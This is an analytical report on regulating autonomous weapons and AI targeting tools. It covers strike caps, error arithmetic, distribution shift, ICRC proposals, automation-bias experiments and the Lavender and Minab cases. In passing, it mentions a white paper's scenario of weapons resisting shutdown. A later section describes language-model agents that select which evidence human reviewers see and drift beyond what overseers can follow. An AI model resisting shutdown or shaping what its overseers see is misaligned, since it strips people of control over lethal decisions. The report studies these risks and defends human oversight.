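A cap on the number of strikes limits how much harm a mistaken weapon can do. To set the cap, the commander must know how many warheads the weapon carries and how large an area each one affects. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a precedent, exempting a weapon from its ban only if the weapon releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Among other conditions, each submunition must also be designed to find and attack a single object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself.

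### An illustrative calculation

The longer a weapon searches, the more civilian vehicles it is likely to encounter. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon searches 20 square kilometres an hour for two hours, in an area with 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. It encounters 20 × 2 × 5 = 200 civilian vehicles. If it has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a target, the expected number of errors is 200 × 0.005 = 1, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

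| Search | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| One hour | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Two hours, with four times the traffic | 800 | 4 | 98% |

If a weapon mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for targets, it is more likely than not to make a wrongful strike during a two-hour search. To bring the chance below 5%, it would have to mistake no more than about one civilian vehicle in 3,900. Halving the search time reduces the risk, but refugee traffic can offset the reduction. At the 0.5% error rate, a weapon with several warheads has a 26% chance of making two or more wrongful strikes in the full two hours. A limit of one strike would rule that out, but it would prevent the first error only if the weapon had already used its strike on a real target.

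The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. By that standard, all three searches in the table would probably be indiscriminate.

The percentages assume that encounters are independent, so one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. In practice, mistakes often have a common cause, such as fog, a decoy or a local make of van that resembles an army vehicle. Suppose the software makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth the low sun leads it to mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for targets. The average error rate is still 0.5%, and the expected number of errors per two-hour search is still one, but a search on the bad day would produce about ten mistakes if the weapon had enough warheads. Cutting the search to an hour would halve that number, but the chance of any mistake in a search on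 a given day would stay at about 10%, because the first mistake on a bad day would nearly always come within the hour. Other weapons running the same software would fail on the same day. A commander who knows only the average error rate cannot tell whether mistakes will occur independently or cluster on bad days.

### Fixed missions and ways to stop

These limits are of little use if the weapon can change them. The December 2025 draft therefore says that a system should not be able to modify its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning while it operates. Türkiye objected that a later version was too broad, arguing that a system must still be able to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission when an enemy jams the radio link. It proposed letting people authorise the later use of a system that has modified itself, instead of requiring them to approve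 every change in advance. Distinguishing changes of route, such as flying around a storm, from changes to what the weapon may attack, such as widening its search area, could settle part of this disagreement.

The ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off wherever this is feasible. Where it is not, it says the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup must make it inert once it no longer serves its purpose. A 1907 convention already required certain sea mines to become harmless when their user lost control of them. SIPRI adds that such a mechanism could respond to a malfunction or to the weapon leaving its permitted area.

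The commander must know what triggers the mechanism that enforces a limit and what happens next. A munition that self-destructs on leaving its permitted area may explode above a village. A mechanism triggered only by a boundary or a timer will not respond if civilians enter the permitted area before the time is up.

The ICRC holds that features built into a weapon and instructions given in advance do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, which continues after launch. A commander cannot use the weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to stop it. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use it instead.

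### Testing and predicting weapons that learn

The 0.5% in the calculation would have to come from tests, and test results are a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in use unless the conditions are similar. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about AI in general. For example, image classifiers that did well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did worse on newly collected images.

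Distribution shift is the engineering term for a mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it operates in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. The inputs may look different, for example because the light has changed. The mix of categories may also change while each category looks the same, as when refugees' cars begin to outnumber army trucks. A shift is harder to handle when the same image now calls for a different answer, as when a bus stops carrying troops.

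*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) notes that a long war produces such shifts by itself, for example when an army changes its uniforms. The white paper argues that no amount of testing can capture every risk. It reports no experiments, and its more dramatic scenarios, such as weapons that resist being shut down, go well beyond its evidence. But its warning about drift matches what engineers report about civilian systems.

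One response is to have the software detect when conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the example of a search-and-rescue drone, and considers how quickly a detector reacts as well as whether it detects the shift. Speed matters even more for a munition, since an alarm after the dive is useless. Programming the weapon to hold fire when its estimated uncertainty is high has a similar weakness. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can also fail under distribution shift, so it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer in the conditions where holding fire matters most.

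Testers can also vary the conditions on purpose. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for software that predicts how other road users will move, but it acknowledges that its three kinds of variation do not cover everything a vehicle may encounter. Autonomous weapons are harder to test than cars because an enemy is trying to fool them. The ICRC considers them inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, both for this reason and because they may interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways.

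AI agents plan and carry out tasks in many steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that an agent's success rate can vary substantially when it repeats an identical task, so one successful test is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. It proposes running the same task many times with the model, tools and starting memory unchanged to measure how much variation is normal. Supervisors could then look for behaviour outside that range. During long missions, problems may appear only in the sequence of steps, and a test that compares inputs with outputs would miss them.

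GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, distinguishes systems that finish learning before deployment from those that continue learning during operations. Lawyers can in principle review the first kind, because they examine the same weapon that soldiers will use. The second kind keeps changing after the review, so the review soon becomes out of date. An army could avoid this problem by freezing the software before launch, though frozen software can still meet conditions that its training did not cover.

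Tests of particular scenarios can still support narrow claims, such as that a weapon reliably recognises a certain tank in open country in daylight. Limits on area, time and target can then keep the weapon within the conditions tested.

### What the Red Cross wants to forbid

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. One of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor in August 2026 that it does not want to ban them all.

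The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Existing law already forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC likens using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind. It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning after activation, and about complex swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that nobody programmed. A commander might know only the probabilities of what such a swarm will do.

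How many weapons this would forbid depends on what counts as sufficient. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty", which a well-tested weapon with frozen software might achieve. But it also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to systems that learn during use. A broad reading could cover most weapons that recognise targets from images. The case for banning weapons that change after launch is much stronger than the case for banning all weapons that contain a trained model.

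The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds, for instance by surrendering, and a machine may fail to recognise the change. The commander would have to foresee such changes at launch, for people she has not identified. The ICRC adds that large numbers of these weapons could keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight and leave no survivors, which might violate the rule against conducting hostilities on the basis that no one will be left alive. In its 2026 working paper, it also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

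The ICRC's main precedent for limiting autonomous weapons is the law on landmines. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. A year later, most states banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ICRC thinks bans work best before armies depend on a weapon, as with blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets. It says autonomous weapons are currently used against objects, so a ban now on using them against people would require armies to give up relatively little.

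One objection, which SIPRI observes, is that the ethical concern about machines killing people could extend to attacks on tanks and other vehicles and buildings with people inside. This objection does not defeat the ICRC's narrower legal argument, which is based on how quickly a target's status changes, because a tank's status is more stable than that of a soldier on foot.

For the weapons that remain lawful, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The law also lets armies attack objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, or a hotel that houses troops. Whether these are lawful targets depends on circumstances and sometimes on the enemy's intentions, which are very hard to include in a target profile. An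 army could still attack the hotel, but a person would have to select it.

This rule has a military drawback, since soldiers who travel in ordinary pickup trucks would be safe from autonomous attack. It also leaves some civilians at risk, because a tank can stand next to a clinic. The ICRC therefore adds limits on time, area and the number of strikes, and would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The commander's radar truck from the earlier example is military by nature, but a two-hour search beside a town would still break these rules.

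### Should the limits vary with context?

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks on 1 September 2026, shows that the American delegation questioned whether all the listed measures are always necessary, particularly the rule against self-modification and the requirement for deactivation. The delegation said that people must make good-faith judgements based on the information they have at the time, and that a specific finding of legality is not always practically possible. The ICRC demands considerably more, since it wants users to assess every possible strike in advance.

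South Korea likewise regarded the measures as examples, and said that what is feasible depends on the situation, the people and the weapon. Singapore, in a related dispute over definitions, pointed out that nobody can fix the exact circumstances of an attack beforehand, because the weather and the enemy may change them. Uniform limits could also do harm. For a ship far out at sea, a low cap on the number of strikes by its missile defence system might leave it defenceless against a large salvo without protecting any civilian.

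The cap on the number of strikes was the most contested limit that day. The chair had proposed deleting it because the draft already limited the scale of operations. Türkiye supported the deletion, arguing that a fixed number makes little sense when many platforms operate together. Italy thought that a cap would not provide effective control and might lead states to field more systems. Italy has a point, since ten drones with one strike each can do as much damage as one drone with ten, but this is a reason to cap strikes across the whole operation rather than for each drone. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied that a system able to attack an unlimited number of times seems neither lawful nor acceptable.

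Ireland replied that the longer a weapon operates, the wider the gap grows between a person's judgement and the use of force, and that a decision made once before activation gradually loses its meaning. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, but did not ask for constant direct control.

The exercises behind SIPRI's report support part of each position. Participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found that probably no single combination of limits would suit every case. But the report concludes that most foreseeable situations require controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people interact with it. When one of these is weak, the others have to be stricter. For example, if jamming makes supervision impossible, there is a stronger case for limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter flight.

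## The person who approves or supervises an attack

When a weapon stays in radio contact, a person can approve each strike, or watch and stop strikes that should not go ahead. Officers who use decision-support software also approve or reject the targets it proposes. Their approval is a real decision only if they could have reached a different conclusion and acted on it.

Suppose an officer's screen shows a warehouse that the software has labelled a missile store. He needs time to examine the evidence, but armies buy such software to save time, so he may have little. In one minute he can check that the coordinates match the picture, but he probably can't find out whether the picture is recent.

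The officer also needs information from outside the system he is checking. If the software took its label for the warehouse from a database and he looks the warehouse up in the same database, he will only see the entry the software used. A new photograph or a report from someone who has been inside would provide an independent check.

The person who approves or supervises an attack has to know when the software tends to be wrong, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly overall but fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

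Finally, he needs the authority to refuse. If he has to prove the software wrong before he can reject a target, or if his superiors judge him by how many targets he approves, he may keep the formal right to say no and hardly ever use it.

### Approving a strike and stopping one

If an officer must approve each strike, the weapon does not attack when no response arrives, but if a supervisor can only veto strikes, it attacks anyway. A response may not arrive because the person is distracted or the radio link is broken.

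A supervisor's veto also depends on how much warning he gets. If a munition sends an alert showing its target 20 seconds before impact, and he takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to study the picture and 3 to send the order to abort, he has 2 seconds to spare. If three munitions send alerts at once, he can examine only one target properly, and the other two munitions will strike unless he aborts them without looking. If the munitions needed his approval to strike, they would have to wait for it.

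Proposals for supervision differ in how much power the supervisor should have to intervene. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites a survey of the debate by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University. Some contributors ask for the ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks, others for "sufficient time" to intervene, and the strictest for direct control at all times. The commentary favours strict control because AI systems can absorb the biases of their makers and training data, for example by treating every man of military age as a fighter. But constant control would not correct such a bias if the supervisor saw only the label "fighter" and could not check it.

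Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. A supervisor with a veto is especially vulnerable to the second error, because the attack proceeds if they do nothing.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. People contributed too, because established practice was to default to the automated settings. When automatic operation is routine, anyone who wants to hold fire has to go against both the machine and the unit's habits, usually within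 seconds.

Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Researchers call the tendency to reject good automated advice "algorithm aversion".

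### How many errors get through

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of which would be unlawful to attack, and reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the 900 lawful ones. The result then depends on how many of the 100 unlawful targets they reject.

| | Reviewers catch 20% of errors | Reviewers catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 |
| Correct targets approved | 855 | 855 |
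| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In both cases, the army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

Careful review takes many people. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes per target, the same work would take 167 hours and require 21 officers, each working an eight-hour shift.

The number of wrong targets approved depends on how many targets the software proposes as well as how well people review them. If the software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, approving them all without review lets 100 wrong targets through. If it proposes 10,000 with the same error rate, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors still let 200 through.

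More accurate software would help, though perhaps by less than its accuracy suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If the software got only 10 of the 1,000 targets wrong, careful reviewers who caught 80% of the errors would miss 2. Complacent reviewers who caught only 20% would miss 8, which is still fewer than the 20 that careful reviewers would miss if the software made 100 errors.

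### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing their sources, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to a summary of the article by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had selected each person or examining the raw intelligence. One source described the people approving targets as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male.

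The sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that the military approved the system's extensive use after a random sample produced this figure, and that Lavender marked tens of thousands of people. At 20 seconds each, an officer could go through 180 names in an hour. About 18 of them would be wrongly marked, and checking their sex would catch only the women, not a man with a loose connection to a militant group.

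By this account, officers lacked the time and information for a real review, and pressure from superiors made it harder to refuse. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer said.

In its reply to *The Guardian*, the Israeli military gives a very different account. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It says the database is not a list of people the military may attack, that analysts must independently verify each target, and that commanders weigh civilian harm for each strike.

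The two accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but only partly over how people reviewed its output. The military describes what its directives require, while the sources describe what officers did, so both accounts of the review could be true if officers ignored the directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

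Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made an important part of the decision when they set that level, before any officer reviewed a name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice, not an average for the whole army.

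### Iran and the school in Minab

The total number of targets struck in the war with Iran rose from just over 1,000 on the first day to 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told *Newsweek* that Maven and similar systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs the war, had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. Reviewers therefore had more targets to check and fewer specialists in civilian harm to help them.

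Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead in the first-day strike on the primary school in Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but by the time of the strike it had its own walls, entrances and playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some American analysts had noticed these changes.

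The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes how this information got lost. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019 with a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. American doctrine includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

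Reports disagree about how far AI was to blame for the school strike. In March, Albergotti wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. His sources blamed the human analysts, and he argued that software would have been less likely to miss the school. In September, Chennamkulath summarised a Bloomberg report on an unpublished Pentagon investigation, which found outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

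These accounts could all be largely correct. Analysts may have listed the compound years earlier, Maven may have recommended it based on that entry, and an officer may have approved the strike. The evidence that the database was outdated is much stronger than the evidence that Maven made any particular error. But if an officer did approve the strike, he lacked the one fact that should have stopped it, and spending longer on the same file would not have revealed that fact.

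### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

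Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. But switching can correct a mistake as well as introduce one, so these figures measure reliance on AI and not automation bias alone.

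Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check it, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the risk when the AI made a mistake was about double these figures. Estimates adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

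Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is less convincing, because they counted people as rejecting advice whenever they did not switch answers. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it, and not because they distrust the AI.

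The task was also easier than approving strikes in several ways. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer using Maven starts from the software's proposal. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for fatigue or for a long run of good advice to make people complacent. It did not test whether people fail to act when a system raises no alarm, so it provides little evidence about supervisors who can only veto an attack.

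Research outside the military suggests that motivation affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging because military reviewers have far more at stake than online workers, but they may not have the time to act on that motivation.

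### When software decides what the reviewer sees

Even a careful officer with enough time can judge only the evidence he is shown. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* argues that AI agents could take over the judgements that determine what he is shown, so his final decision would no longer explain much about the attack.

The argument concerns agents built around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such an agent turns an instruction into a plan, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and tries again until it assesses the task as complete. For example, a commander might tell the agent that one of several trucks carries a hostage and ask it to find that truck. The agent could search the video, detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and send a drone for a closer look. With older software, someone would have had to program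 that search in advance.

Each of these abilities moves some judgement away from people. The agent chooses what further evidence to collect and when to consult a human. It interprets evidence, for instance by deciding whether two sensors that report different speeds have detected the same vehicle. It divides the commander's goal into smaller ones and can reorder them as the situation changes. It also remembers earlier events, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the officer.

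The paper compares the officer to a prosecutor who receives a selective file from the police. The file includes evidence that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the police officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. The paper holds that human judgement counts only if it helps explain why one target was struck and not another. By this standard, approval at the end is not enough if an agent has selected and described the evidence.

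One reply is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. The paper argues that an agent which keeps revising its goals and drawing on new memories may move so far from its developers' intentions that those intentions no longer explain the result. Another reply is that people could monitor the agent as it works. According to the paper, probably no one could follow so many steps in real time without another AI, which would in turn have to interpret what the first was doing.

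The argument is a good explanation of why a final signature can be worth little, but it doesn't establish that agents are worse than what they replace. At Minab, commanders didn't get the crucial evidence because a tool was disconnected and a database was outdated, much as the prosecutor didn't get what the police officer withheld. That failure didn't require an agent. Human analysts also decide what to leave out of a file. The officer's judgement may still affect the outcome if, before the strike, he can open the original evidence, see what the agent discarded and question its description.

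It is also unclear how widely armies use such agents. The paper discusses Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, but finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

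The paper calls a ban on using agents for these tasks unrealistic. It recommends new tests, safeguards that do not rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. It also warns governments not to rely on human approval for safety where that approval has no real effect.

### What might make approval more than a formality

The cadets' results give some support for training. They were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice, and they paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). However, training may not explain the difference, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were already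 better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they took the test three years later. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also raises the possibility that a short course could increase overreliance by giving officers just enough knowledge to feel confident.

A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective interface designs get people to think critically about a system's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A targeting system could have the officer identify the building from a recent image before showing its own label, and could display the date of every source. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before seeing the advice, but the experiments did not compare this order with showing the advice first.

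A slower tempo would give reviewers time to look for other evidence. The experimental support for this is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but these rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. An army could limit how many targets each officer approves in an hour, though some mobile targets would then escape. Extra time is most useful for targets that don't move, such as buildings, provided that reviewers use it to get new information.

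A second reviewer could help considerably if the two reviewers made independent mistakes. In the example with 100 wrong targets, two reviewers who each catch 80% would leave 4, and two who each catch 20% would leave 64. But if both rely on the same outdated database, the second will miss the same school as the first. The aircraft experiments tested individuals, so they don't show how much a second person would add. The repeated reviews at Minab suggest that a second reviewer should start from a different source.

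Software could provide that source. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Some targeting experts propose automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This might well have saved the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. But officers could come to trust the second system as uncritically as the first.

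None of this helps if officers are not free to refuse. Kahn and colleagues point out that commanders may write procedures that instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the commanders are at fault. An army could test its officers by adding known false targets to realistic exercises, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. This would show whether officers catch closer to 20% or 80% of errors, and whether that changes when they have to work faster.

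## Whether a machine can apply the law on who may be attacked

Some lawyers and engineers think software could apply the law of war more reliably than people, who approve unlawful targets when they are rushed or badly informed. But the law requires several different judgements, and a weapon may be able to make only some of them. Software that recognises a tank may be unable to tell a fighter in ordinary clothes from a farmer, notice that a soldier is surrendering, or judge whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it would cause. Whether a machine should make these judgements, even if it made them well, is a separate moral question.

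*Beyond the Ban*, an article comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers, calls the two sides of this dispute "techno-pessimists" and "techno-optimists". On the pessimist side, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities needed to follow the rules. Schmitt and Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that this argument confuses a weapon that is unlawful in itself with an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. For example, Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could still have used them lawfully against troops in open desert.

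By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, provided it cannot stray into places where civilians live, but such a weapon would be unlawful from the start if it were designed to attack people in cities. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

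This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it has little bearing on weapons that armies would use near civilians. GIGA ranks demilitarised zones as the easiest setting because few civilians are there, front lines as harder because the fighting moves fast, and cities as the hardest because fighters live and move among civilians.

### Recognising a military object

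A weapon can recognise a tank or a warship only if its sensor readings differ from those of civilian objects. Schmitt and Thurnher noted in 2013 that sensors could already measure an object's shape, size, speed, material and type of propulsion, and pick up its radio signals. According to Ukrainian accounts, some Russian drones were using machine vision by 2026 to find and strike targets by themselves.

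Machines are better at this than at any of the other tasks, and some of the early doubts are now out of date. The roboticist Noel Sharkey thought that sensors might show that something was human but little else. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) expected machines to achieve at most some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, but they did so in less than fifteen.

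Recognition still fails in bad conditions, as the Pentagon's figures for Maven in poor weather show. Even correct recognition may settle only part of the legal question. Sharkey gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars. It can check a signal against its database to establish that the radar is not friendly, but it would dive on a radar that somebody had mounted on top of a school just as readily as on one that guides anti-aircraft guns.

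People also misidentify targets. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of those that people operate. If so, an autonomous weapon should be compared with a trained crew using the same sensors in the same conditions, and an accuracy figure for the software alone is not enough.

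### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area in a day, of which 20 are military and 980 are civilian. A detector flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It therefore raises 19 correct alarms (20 × 0.95) and about 20 false ones (980 × 0.02). The manufacturer could truthfully say that the detector classifies 98% of vehicles correctly, but if a weapon attacked everything the detector flagged, about half of its targets would be civilian.

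The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles that are military to begin with:

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |

An army that tested the detector on a range full of tanks would get a result like the top row or better, and might then use the weapon on a road where the bottom row applies. To make 95% of the alarms correct when 20 vehicles are military, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

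A second detector that works by different means could achieve more. Suppose one analyses images and the other radio signals, both have the original error rates, and their mistakes are independent. If the weapon attacks only when both classify a vehicle as military, it will flag about 18 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so 98% of its targets will be military, but it will miss two military vehicles instead of one. The gain shrinks if something can fool both detectors, such as a decoy that looks like an army truck and transmits like one.

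The same arithmetic applies to people, but an officer who hears that a nearby town is being evacuated can expect more civilian traffic and demand stronger evidence before attacking. Software can make the same adjustment only if someone has designed it to do so and it receives the news.

### Telling a fighter from a civilian

An attacker may target members of a state's armed forces and those members of an organised armed group whose continuous function is to fight. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that everyone else is a civilian, whom an attacker may target only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who plants a roadside bomb is a lawful target while he does it. If that was his only part in the war, he is protected again when he ploughs his field the next day.

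No sensor measures a person's function in an armed group, so a weapon has to rely on what the advocacy group Article 36 calls "proxy indicators", such as contours, features and gestures. A rifle is a poor indicator where herders and shopkeepers also carry rifles and some fighters don't. Better evidence would include who the person is, what he has done over days or weeks, and what is happening around him. If an attacker still doubts whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires him to treat that person as one, but it doesn't set a percentage of doubt at which this rule applies.

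Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding their intentions, which a robot could not do. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, added that the decision often depends on subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language. People can read these cues because they identify with other people. This argument is strong for a soldier at a checkpoint but weaker for a drone pilot, who can't hear the people on the ground.

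Schmitt and Thurnher reply that pilots routinely fire at targets too far away to see, and that nobody seriously calls those weapons unlawful for lacking emotional sensitivity. The reply works when the target is an aircraft, which has a distinctive signature, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a man on a city street may be attacked.

Sharkey identified three things that robots needed for this task but lacked: adequate sensors, a definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into computer code, and common sense and awareness of the battlefield. He pointed out that Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.

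The lack of a definition that can be written as code matters less than in 2012, because modern software learns from labelled examples, and language models can work with a definition in ordinary words. But people have to supply the labels, and in a war against insurgents, analysts who look at old drone footage often don't know which of the men in it were fighters. If they label every man of military age as a fighter, the software will learn their mistake, and a test that uses the same labels will count it as correct.

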